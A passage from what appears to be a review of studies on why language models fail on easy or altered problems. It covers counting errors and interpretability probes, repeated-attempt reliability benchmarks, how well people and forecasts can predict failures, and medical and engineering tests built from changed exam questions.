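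Probes did much better, even on words they had not been trained on. In the early layers of Qwen2.5 3B, they predicted the number of target letters in a single token with more than 90% accuracy. At the last token of the word, they predicted the total for the whole word with more than 80% accuracy. Accuracy stayed below 80% at the last token of the prompt, where the network produces its answer, so some of the information was lost between those two tokens.

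Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the models got wrong. In Qwen2.5 3B, the last layer raised the probability of the model's wrong answer by about 30 percentage points. The attention step in that layer lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 9 points, and the feed-forward block lowered it by about 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, the last feed-forward block lowered it by about 7.5 points, and attention barely lowered it. The researchers conclude that models often compute the right count and then suppress it.

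Their evidence that the network encodes the correct count is stronger than their evidence that it later suppresses that count. They measured the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the correct one, but only on prompts the model got wrong. On those prompts the model's answer must end up more probable than the correct one, so if no number has much probability in the early layers, the gap must open later, whether or not the network ever favored the correct count. Patching gives some independent support for suppression, since one attention head in Qwen's last layer consistently worked against the correct answer. In the patching results, no single head carried the letter count to the end of the prompt, and many heads each contributed a little.

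### Ten apples in a row

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) removed spelling from the problem by having models count whole words, each a single token. The prompt contained the word "apple" ten times and asked how often it appeared. In another version, "banana" replaced one of the apples, so the correct answer was 9. The table gives the models' answers, which were the same on every run because the software always chose the most probable token.

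| Model | Ten apples, with spaces | Ten apples, with commas | Nine apples and a banana, with spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 10 | 8 |

Venkatesh trained probes on lists of 3 to 15 repeated words. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probes predicted the count almost perfectly from the first layer onward. Venkatesh then used the logit lens to find where the wrong answer appeared. When the vector entered layer 14 of 16, the leading number was 12. It was still 12 after the attention step and became 8 after the feed-forward block. The leading number after this block was 8 at all five lengths tested between 8 and 15, so the block was writing 8 regardless of the count. The other two models that failed on ten apples had a similar block at about the same relative depth.

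Venkatesh concludes that the network represents the count correctly until this block overwrites it. The removal experiments support only part of that claim. Removing the block never produced the correct answer in Llama 3.2 1B, which still answered 8 for lists of 9, 10 and 11 words, and answered 16 for lists of 12 and 15.

The results for Llama 3.2 3B were better. Venkatesh replaced the late block's output with its average output on lists of different words. The model then answered correctly for 8, 9 and 11 words, gave an answer one too high for 10 and 12, and answered 14 for 15. The block contributes to the error, but other parts of the network do too.

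The error also depends on the prompt's formatting and wording. Llama 3.2 3B counted correctly when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words. With spaces, two of four other wordings of the question gave 10 and two gave 8. Llama 3.2 1B correctly counted ten 1s and ten 0s, but answered 9 for ten 7s. Venkatesh takes this as a sign that the faulty block responds to words and not to digits. But the correct answer, 10, is made up of the digits 1 and 0, so the model may have been repeating what it had just read. Most of these results come from a single prompt per condition.

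### Identical lists for seven models

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026), Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues used larger models and more varied lists. They asked seven models how many items were inside a pair of brackets and told them to return only a number. The 1,300 lists had 3 to 15 items each. Some contained common English words, and others contained rare words, words in other languages or random strings of letters and digits. The last column of the table comes from a separate set of 520 lists of common words.

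| Model | Correct on common words | Correct on random strings | Typical wrong answers on common words | True count readable when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | 93% | Too high | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | 92% | A nearby even number | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58% | 77% | A nearby even number | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | 70% | An even number, usually too low | 93% |
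| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 54% | Too low | 96% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | 46% | Often a nearby even number, usually too low | 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | 45% | A few mid-sized numbers, such as 8, 9 and 11 | 95% |

The errors were sometimes very regular. Qwen2.5 32B counted every list of 10 common words correctly but only 5% of the lists of 11, for which it tended to answer 12. As with GPT-4's letter counts, the frequency of numbers in ordinary text might explain such errors. Ait Hou and colleagues tested this for OLMo by counting how often numbers appeared in 50,000 of its training documents. Accuracy was higher overall for more frequent numbers, but this did not hold for lists of eight or more items.

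The researchers also compared the Qwen models with versions from before instruction training. Those versions already did better on even lengths than on odd ones, and instruction training widened the gap. They could not identify which training examples were responsible.

When the models were wrong, probes still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels were right only about 7% of the time, so the original probes were not simply memorizing noise.

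Similar wrong answers are evidently a poor guide to what is going wrong inside a network. Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B make similar mistakes, so the researchers tested whether the same repair would work on both. They multiplied the output of a late feed-forward block by −0.5, which reverses its effect and halves its strength. This corrected about 20% of the failures on odd-length lists in Qwen2.5 32B and 25% in Qwen2.5 14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma. In one check on Qwen, it fixed 84 answers but broke 182. The researchers then predicted that it would have almost no effect on Mistral Small 24B, but it corrected 28% of the failures there.

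### Readable information may go unused

A probe can succeed for reasons that have little to do with counting. In Venkatesh's lists, each extra apple makes the prompt one token longer, so any trace of the prompt's length would let a probe predict the count. The same may be true of lists of common words, most of which are probably single tokens. A network could work out the answer from the length, but only if it had learned to convert length into a count.

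Ait Hou and colleagues found signs that their probes were not reading a general scale of quantity. A probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items predicted about 10 for longer lists and was never right on lists of 11 to 15. But when the training data included both shorter and longer lists and left out only one length between 11 and 14, the probe was right on that length more than 70% of the time.

Another of their results shows that a probe can read a number from the network that doesn't determine its answer. On lists that the models got wrong, the true count was easier to read than the number the model gave, which probes identified correctly only 40% to 76% of the time. The repair experiments are a better test of what the network uses, and their effects were small or mixed.

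All three counting studies also asked for the number immediately. When Ait Hou and colleagues told Qwen2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B to list the items first, accuracy on short lists rose to between 97% and 100%. Asking the Qwen and Gemma models how many arguments they would pass to a tool did not help in the same way, and they still did worse on odd lengths.

The models in the counting studies have between 1 and 72 billion parameters and are at least a year older than the leading systems of late 2026. Outside researchers can't run these experiments on most of the leading systems, because the developers don't release the weights. The leading systems may have similar mechanisms, but these studies can't show that they do.

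### Does tokenization hide the letters?

A popular explanation for counting errors is that tokens hide individual letters from the model. If this explained all counting errors, the network would contain no information about letter counts, and text that splits into more tokens would be harder to count.

Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, points out that letters can still be counted after tokenization, because the number of r's in a word is the sum of the r's in its tokens. For "strawberry", split into "str", "aw" and "berry", that is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. A vocabulary is finite, so a network could in principle store the number of each letter in every token and add the numbers up. It would first have to learn each token's spelling, which the token itself doesn't show.

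Datta and colleagues' probes could read letter counts even from tokens they had not trained on, which suggests that models do learn much about the letters in their tokens. But tokenization still seems to make letter counting harder, since spelling information helped the small model that Rabe and colleagues trained. Boman also cites a study by Fu and colleagues in which errors were associated with the number of tokens in a word, its length and its repeated letters. In long sums, the way tokenization groups digits affects how some models line up the numbers.

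The explanation does not work for the apples, because each one is a single token. It also fails to predict Ait Hou and colleagues' results. Their random strings had about four times as many tokens per item as the common words, yet all seven models counted them 7 to 24 percentage points more accurately. This is good evidence against the idea that more tokens always make counting harder. But random strings are more distinctive than ordinary words, which may make them easier to tell apart. The result therefore doesn't rule out every explanation based on how the text enters the network.

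Boman proposes isolating the effect of tokenization by giving a model the same text divided into tokens in different ways. This would be a fairer test than the common one of putting spaces between letters, which changes the text as well as the tokens. Boman has not yet reported results.

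## Repeated testing and how well failures can be predicted

Outside researchers can't examine the internals of most leading models, but they can ask a model the same question many times. Suppose one model has a 3% chance of error on every question, while another is always right on 97% of questions and always wrong on the rest. Both average 97% accuracy, and only repeated testing can tell them apart. Asking a question again would often expose a mistake by the first model, but never one by the second.

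### Humanity's First Exam

On November 24, 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published Humanity's First Exam, which measures how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. They tested 18 models on 544 prompts. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front are not steaming. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word.

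The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers sampled each prompt six times, with no system prompt, web search or code.

Two measures with similar names describe repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k are correct. The exam's main score, family pass^4, requires four correct answers to each of the four prompts in a family, or 16 in all. If a model answers the four prompts correctly with probabilities p₁ to p₄, and its attempts at each prompt are independent, its chance of passing the family is

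(p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)⁴.

Pass^4 penalizes occasional mistakes heavily. The usual way to estimate it from six attempts is to take the share of the 15 possible sets of four attempts that contain no mistakes. If five of the six attempts are right, only five of those sets contain no mistakes, so the estimate for that prompt is one-third.

The top five models had single-attempt accuracy of 96% to 98% but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on both measures, with 97.8% and 92.4%. On family pass^4, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models 18.6%. With 136 families, the 95% margin of error for Astra's family pass^4 score is at most about 4.5 points.

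People also made mistakes. Faisal reports that a seed question stayed in the exam only if at least three of four human raters answered it correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models were therefore more accurate than the average rater. A person who had to give 16 correct answers in a row would presumably make mistakes sometimes too.

### What independent errors would predict

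If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, a model's single-attempt accuracy would determine how often it got a whole set of answers right.

| Accuracy per answer | Four answers all correct | Sixteen answers all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 97% | 88.5% | 61.4% |
| 98% | 92.2% | 72.4% |

The leading models' average of 85.8% should be compared with the 61.4% expected for 16 answers, the number in each family, rather than the 88.5% for four. All five models scored much higher than independent errors would produce. Even the lowest score, 80.5%, is above the 72.4% that independent errors would give a model with 98% accuracy.

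This gap means that errors cluster in certain families. At Astra's accuracy of 97.8%, independent errors would leave about 30% of families with at least one wrong answer, but only 7.6% had any. Those families averaged about 4.6 wrong answers out of 16, compared with 1.2 if errors were independent. A score well below the independent prediction would have meant that errors were spread more evenly across families than chance would produce.

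Astra's average of 4.6 wrong answers could mean that it gets one variation wrong nearly every time and the other three right, or that it is unreliable on all four. In the first case, its results differ between near-identical problems, while in the second, they differ between runs of the same prompt. Family pass^4 is close to zero in both cases, so it doesn't show which one occurred. The top five models all scored 100% on family pass@4, which Faisal describes as solving a family at least once, but they could still have failed a single variation on every attempt.

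### How the choice of questions affects the failure rates

Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models get wrong. They began with widely shared social media posts about elementary errors, sorted the errors by the skill involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. In May and June 2026 they asked each of five models every candidate question four times: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. The question also had to be simple, relatable and shocking when a leading model failed it.

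The failure rates are therefore higher than they would be on a random set of easy questions. Suppose only a fifth of easy questions pass the filter, and a model gets 2.2% of those wrong and 0.1% of the others. Its error rate over all easy questions would be about 0.5%, less than a quarter of its rate on the exam. The true ratio could be quite different, and people also ask models much harder questions, so the exam's figures aren't estimates of how often a model fails in everyday use.

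Some questions probably passed the filter by chance. If each of the 20 answers had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 33%. The exam therefore probably mixes questions that expose persistent weaknesses with questions that a model happened to get wrong once.

The filter may also affect the rankings. Four of the five models used to select the questions came from Google or Anthropic. If later models share weaknesses with earlier ones from the same developer, the exam may be somewhat harder for Gemini and Claude than for OpenAI's models. The size of this effect is unknown. It doesn't affect the comparison with independent errors, because that comparison uses each model's own accuracy.

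### Images and extra reasoning

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23%, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Part of the 73% reflects the exam's content, since 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include images. Allowing for that, errors were still about twice as common on prompts with images as on text-only prompts.

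Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbolic tasks. A plausible explanation is that a chain of thought can correct a bad inference but can't supply a detail the network missed in the image. For example, if a model sees five mugs when there are four, counting them step by step will still give five.

More inspection does not reliably solve the problem. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), models answered questions about scientific images and could use code and image tools. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% to 59%. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show what more inspection would do for either one.

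A large share of the errors on the exam are visual, which limits what it can show about familiar-looking problems, because misreading an image is a different mistake from reciting the solution to the wrong puzzle. The text questions are more relevant. Eight families require a model to manipulate symbols strictly by rule and ignore their meaning, and 13 require it to follow instructions that go against what it would normally output. The overall score combines these with the visual tasks.

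### Errors that change between runs and errors that don't

Artificial Analysis ran each of its 161 image tasks three times, which gives more direct evidence about variation between runs. Models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. Gemini 4 Carbon solved 103 tasks on all three runs, and GPT-6 Astra solved 101. When two models can solve the same number of tasks, the less consistent one scores lower because it fails some runs on tasks it can solve.

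Other failures repeat exactly. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) shows a photograph of a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. The expected answer is yes, in the existing gaps. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash each answered no all three times. Elorian chose which examples to show, so they don't establish how common such errors are, but they show that an answer can be wrong even when a model repeats it and other companies' models agree. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* similarly found that different model families made identical errors on the hardest questions.

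Consistently correct answers also do not show that a model can tell when driving is needed, since a model that always recommends driving would pass every repeat of the car wash question.

Agents, which use a model to carry out tasks over many steps, vary more between runs. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* found a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model it tested. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in highly structured settings and barely any on open-ended tasks. An agent can take different actions on each run, so these results combine the model's own variation with the effects of the agent's actions.

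### Why difficulty is a poor guide for users

An error rate of a few percent would cause less trouble if people could tell which questions were risky. Difficulty is the obvious guide, because people expect anyone who can solve hard problems to solve easy ones too. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this expectation on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing text or data. The study estimated the share of people who would fail each question and used 15 natural wordings for each type of task.

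Models generally did worse on questions that people find harder, but there was rarely a difficulty level below which a model stopped making errors. The main exception was easy science questions, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones.

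Someone who wants to hand over all the easy work without checking it needs an error rate close to zero below some recognizable level of difficulty, so an average trend is little help. The researchers give the example of a model that can add 50-digit numbers but fails on "Add 3913 and 92", then succeeds when the user writes "3913 + 92 =".

The same study found that early models often avoided answering, while larger models with more training to follow instructions more often gave a plausible wrong answer. Human checkers often missed these errors on difficult questions. These models are now old, and the best models of 2026 do far better on such tasks. The results are therefore better evidence that higher accuracy need not create a safe zone than of where current models fail.

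### What people infer from a correct answer

Users also judge a model by the answers they have already seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* measured these judgments. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its response to another question, and could then revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other.

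When people did generalize, they could be badly wrong. In one case, Llama 2 70B correctly worked out who was playing which position after several soccer players traded places. This made people more confident that it could answer a similar question, but it failed on a version with almost the same wording.

A stronger model can do worse than a weaker one when people choose the questions. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics, and so get more wrong answers than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic.

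To measure this effect, the researchers gave each question a score of

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is a person's confidence that it will be right, and α is the cost of trusting a wrong answer relative to the benefit of trusting a correct one. They normalized the average to lie between 0 and 1. With α = 1, which suits someone who uses a model whenever they are more than 50% confident, GPT-4 had the highest score of eight models, at 0.569. With α = 99, which suits someone who needs 99% confidence, it had the lowest, at 0.379.

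The reversal could be due to chance. The best model at the 99% level, the small Alpaca 7B, scored 0.392, only 0.013 higher than GPT-4, and the researchers estimated these scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using a statistical model to predict people's beliefs. The evidence that people's expectations often don't match a model's abilities is stronger than the evidence that better models make the problem worse.

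*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites work by Dreyfuss and Raux showing that people judge how hard a problem is for a language model by how hard it is for humans, even where the two differ.

People may not become much more careful after seeing an AI tool get an easy question wrong. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants bid to use an AI tool that made errors on either easier or harder tasks. The researchers expected errors on easy tasks to reduce use more, because such errors make a tool seem less predictable. They found evidence that the type of error affected participants' expectations of the tool, but no significant effect on how much participants relied on it. An exploratory analysis suggested an effect among people who rarely read or watch material about AI.

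### Forecasting success on individual questions

Statistical forecasts can do better than intuition. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to use a question's demands to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, social understanding and scientific knowledge. A language model then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more. It also rated how hard each answer would be to guess.

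Two of the scales are especially relevant to problems that look familiar or are long. One rates how unusual a question is, since a model may have memorized a common one. The other rates the amount of work, since ten simple additions in one question need no more mathematical ability than one but offer more chances for error.

The researchers ran 15 models on the questions and trained a separate forecasting program for each. They used AUROC to measure how well the forecasts separated successes from failures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate models, was 0.84 on questions like those used in training, 0.81 on new types of task and 0.75 on new benchmarks.

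The forecasts were also well calibrated, meaning that the model succeeded about 70% of the time when the forecast chance of success was 70%. The average calibration error was about one percentage point on familiar benchmarks and four on new ones.

A forecast can be well calibrated without identifying failures. If a model is right 97% of the time, a forecast of 97% for every question is perfectly calibrated, but it can't separate the questions the model will get wrong from those it will get right, so its AUROC is 0.5.

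Even a score of 0.84 leaves many failures undetected. Suppose a model gets 3% of questions wrong, and the forecasts for successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width. Checking the 10% of answers with the lowest forecasts would catch about half of the failures, and about one in six of the checked answers would be wrong. With a score of 0.75, checking the same number of answers would catch about a third of the failures. The forecasts could help people decide which answers to check first, but they would not make it safe to accept the rest unchecked.

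The forecasts transferred less well to new benchmarks for reasoning models, with AUROC falling by 0.05 to 0.11, compared with 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a lack of varied and very difficult questions. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses a similar method with 19,535 questions and has the same limitation. None of its questions reaches level 5 on any scale, and 97% are at the two lowest levels for language. Forecasts for more demanding work would have to extrapolate beyond these questions.

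This method may work especially poorly on altered puzzles. The river crossing with a boat big enough for everyone requires almost no reasoning and looks very common, so the ratings would probably lead to a confident forecast of success. But some models get it wrong because it resembles the original puzzle. To predict these failures, the method would need a rating for how closely a question resembles a famous one with a different answer.

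A model's own confidence might also help predict its failures. Researchers at Princeton University found that agents' confidence has become noticeably better calibrated in recent leading models, but that agents have not become consistently better across benchmarks at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would not. Better calibration may therefore help users estimate the overall failure rate more accurately without helping them find the failures. The probes that predicted errors in three-digit addition did help find failures, but they require access to a network's internal activations and cover only one narrow task.

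### Which meaning of "unpredictable" fits which models

There is good evidence that the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on another for models of every generation tested, including the leading ones of late 2026. The most direct evidence comes from agents and from the image tasks that Artificial Analysis repeated. The best models vary much less on elementary questions. Astra made no errors in 92.4% of the exam's families, whose questions were chosen because earlier models had failed them.

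Different results on near-identical problems are well documented for models up to early 2026. For example, results vary widely between versions of the Alice problem that differ only in their numbers. The evidence is less clear for the newest models. Their errors cluster enough to show that some problem families are much riskier than others, but the family score doesn't show whether the risk comes from one variation or from all four.

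The direct evidence that users can't guess where a model will fail comes mostly from GPT-4 and other models released by 2023. Humanity's First Exam shows that current models still fail on questions where people wouldn't expect them to, but it can't measure how often this happens, because its questions were selected so that a failure would be surprising. Such failures are partly predictable, though. Zhou and colleagues' forecasts separated successes from failures much better than chance, even on new benchmarks, so some of the surprise comes from people's expectations of a model rather than randomness in its answers.

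## Studies in medicine, engineering and other high-stakes work

Four language models scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on 793 questions from the Japanese national medical exam, according to *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) notes that leading models also routinely exceed 90% on questions in the style of the United States licensing exam. But exam questions tend to describe typical cases, so a model can do well by recognizing the type of case and recalling the usual answer. To find out how much models depend on this, researchers have changed medical questions much as others changed riddles and puzzles.

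### Exam questions without the expected answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard multiple-choice benchmark, and replaced the correct option in each with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. Six models answered both versions of these questions, reasoning step by step.

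| Model | Original version correct (of 68) | Altered version correct (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 |
| o3-mini | 65 | 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 |

Every model did worse on the altered version. The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had the smallest losses, but these are also the least certain, because six answers out of 68 is a small difference. The published confidence intervals are of limited help because every endpoint is a multiple of 1/74, which suggests that the researchers calculated them on a different number of questions.

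Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. But the altered version also requires a different judgment. A solver can answer an ordinary exam question by picking the best option, even if none is ideal, but has to decide that every other option is unacceptable before choosing "None of the other answers". A model could identify the right treatment and still choose the closest remaining option.

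Two more tests would have helped separate these explanations. Adding "None of the other answers" as a wrong option would have shown whether models avoid it in general, and giving the altered questions to doctors would have shown how much harder they are for people.

Other studies confirm that the format of a medical question affects scores. Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025), in *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, turned multiple-choice questions into open ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.7% with options and 49.2% when it had to write a short answer, which the researchers attribute to reliance on cues in the format. However, seven of the 15 models they tested scored more than three points higher without the options. The two sets of questions also differed somewhat, because some questions could not be made open. The order of the options can matter too. *Performance Gaps and Optimization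 Strategies in Chinese Medical Large Language Models* reports a robustness score of 0.79 on safety and ethics questions after the options were shuffled.

The drops that Bedi and colleagues found are therefore good evidence that exam scores overstate how well these models handle changed questions, but weaker evidence that the models had memorized the answers.

### Questions that punish habitual answers

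For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 new questions to provoke the Einstellung effect, in which people keep using a familiar method where it no longer works. Some questions pair a typical set of symptoms with a fact that rules out the usual diagnosis. Others put a test result near a familiar threshold and add a reason why the threshold doesn't apply. About half include the option to seek more information, which is sometimes the right choice.

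In one question, a patient who has no brain takes an anticoagulant, a drug that makes bleeding more likely. Exam questions often use this detail to point to bleeding in the brain, which this patient cannot have. GPT-4o still described such bleeding as possible, citing the patient's abnormal EEG. An EEG records electrical activity in the brain, so an abnormal result is expected in a patient without one. The right choice was to ask about the patient's history before considering treatment, since the patient's lethargy might not be new.

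Another question involves an unreliable blood pressure reading and an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 followed the usual advice to measure again, but proposed measuring on the forehead with a special cuff that does not exist. DeepSeek-R1 also treated a forehead measurement as possible.

Kim and colleagues ran each model 15 times on every question. DeepSeek-R1 did best, at 52%, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50% and o1 at 48%. Five physicians averaged 66%. The questions require only knowledge that medical students learn early, and at least two of three other physicians had to agree that each question was reasonable for a new graduate. A lack of medical knowledge therefore probably doesn't explain most of the errors.

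But the questions have no original versions for comparison, so we can't tell from the scores how many errors came from habit and how many from other difficulties. The physicians also got a third of the answers wrong. On the 20 questions that most of them missed, they averaged 36% and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 51%. The model was run 15 times on each question. It answered nine of the 20 correctly in at least 11 runs and eight incorrectly in at least 11 runs. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that doctors are unlikely to see such cases in practice, and present the questions as a stress test.

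### Ethics cases with the conflict removed

A 2025 study by Soffer and colleagues tested language models on well-known ethical dilemmas. In a familiar puzzle, a boy and his father are in a car accident, and the surgeon refuses to operate because the boy is the surgeon's son. The usual answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Soffer and colleagues changed the puzzle by stating outright that the surgeon was the boy's father. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother, according to Mount Sinai, the New York health system where some of the researchers work.

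In the usual version of another case, parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child on religious grounds. In the altered version, they have already agreed to it, but many models still recommended overriding their refusal. A hospital that followed this advice could start a dispute with parents who had consented. Mount Sinai's account gives no error rates for either case.

### Newer models and rules that no longer apply

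The models in these three studies date from 2025 or earlier. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) covers newer ones, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it adds misleading context to questions rather than removing the expected answer. Its results therefore can't show whether newer models would do better on the altered questions described above.

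*AusClinBench* (2026) gives evidence of a related problem in ten models tested on Australian clinical policy in July 2026. It traced 153 of the models' wrong answers to their likely origins. In 66% of them the model gave an Australian rule that had since been replaced, in 22% it gave another country's rule, and in 12% it gave a value that matched no rule. Most of these answers would look plausible to someone who remembered the old rule or had trained abroad.

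The 153 answers are about a quarter of the 571 wrong ones, and the rest may have had different causes. Applying an outdated rule also differs from giving the wrong solution to an altered puzzle, because the question contains everything needed to solve the puzzle, but a model can't work out a new policy it has never seen. All ten models improved when they could search the web, which suggests that missing information was part of the problem.

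### Knowing the guideline and doing the calculation

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) compared what ten models know with what they do for a particular patient. On 319 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines, the models scored between 0.975 and 0.997, and the weakest got only eight wrong. On 365 cases built from real laboratory reports, their overall scores ranged from 0.182 to 0.447.

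The reports came with little background and no statement of the clinical problem. Physicians wrote a list of points a good response should contain, and an automated grader checked for each one. The models averaged 0.770 for identifying the relevant information but only 0.392 for clinical calculation, where individual models scored between 0.191 and 0.624. They averaged 0.160 for their recommendations.

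One case concerns the risk of liver scarring in a patient with fatty liver disease. Doctors can estimate this risk with the FIB-4 score:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelet count × √ALT),

where AST and ALT are the levels of two liver enzymes. For an imaginary 60-year-old with an AST of 80, an ALT of 64 and a platelet count of 150, the score is 60 × 80 / (150 × 8) = 4, which indicates a high risk. The arithmetic is trivial for models that can multiply 20-digit numbers. The harder part is recognizing that the laboratory report calls for this calculation when nobody has asked for it.

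The figure of 0.392 is therefore closer to a measure of unexecuted computation than of arithmetic ability, though it may also count calculations that a model did in its hidden reasoning and left out of its reply. When Zhao and colleagues asked two of the models for longer responses, those models scored higher on the benchmark's open-ended cases.

The results show that a nearly perfect score on guideline questions doesn't guarantee that a model will apply the guidelines to a patient. They don't show how much harder the patient cases are, because, as Zhao and colleagues caution, the two sets differ in answer format, scoring and the information supplied. For example, a model can guess on a multiple-choice question, but it earns points on the laboratory cases only by writing the right content.

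### Diagnosis scores that agree with reasoning scores

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, April 2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion. The study gave ten models the records of 300 patients at a large public hospital in South Africa, including scans and laboratory results. Pairs of specialists had agreed on a diagnosis for each patient. A jury of three language models then rated each response from 1 to 5, separately for its diagnosis and its clinical reasoning.

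The two ratings had a correlation of 0.85 and never differed by three points or more. Bassett and colleagues say that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis", although they also say that the full question of how the models reason is beyond the scope of their work.

A model that only matched patterns could produce the same agreement, so the conclusion does not follow. Suppose the model recognizes the typical signs of pneumonia, names the disease and writes the standard justification. The diagnosis and the justification will both get high ratings if the patient has pneumonia, and low ratings if the patient has something else, because the justification will then support the wrong disease. The two ratings would agree closely even if the model had never weighed the evidence for this patient.

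The jury's design makes agreement even more likely. The same three models produced both ratings, and according to the study's methods, they received the specialists' diagnosis but not the patient's notes or the specialists' reasoning. They could check whether a justification sounded sensible and supported the right disease, but not whether it fitted the patient, so they had little basis for their ratings except the diagnosis.

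*Critique of impure reason* distinguishes a reasoning outcome, which is the conclusion, from reasoning behavior, which is the logical path to it. The jury rated a conclusion and a written explanation, but the explanation may not describe that path. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it adds, for example, did not match how it computed the sum. A better test would change one decisive fact in a patient's record and check whether the diagnosis changes too. Bassett and colleagues did not alter any cases this way.

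The study does give strong evidence that the models were useful. The diagnoses from all ten models got higher average ratings than those the hospital's doctors had recorded on the ward. In the 20 cases where models and specialists disagreed most, a more senior panel's diagnoses were closer to those of nine of the models than to the original specialists'. A model can do well on ordinary hospital cases and still fail when a familiar case has an unusual feature.

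### Mechanics problems with an impossible twin

Engineering offers a cleaner test because a computer can prove that a problem has no solution. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 14 models on 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair has a valid version and a flawed one that differs in a single value or assumption. The flawed versions include a beam under a load that would already have made it collapse, a turbine disk spinning fast enough to burst, and a part described as tight after a test has loosened it.

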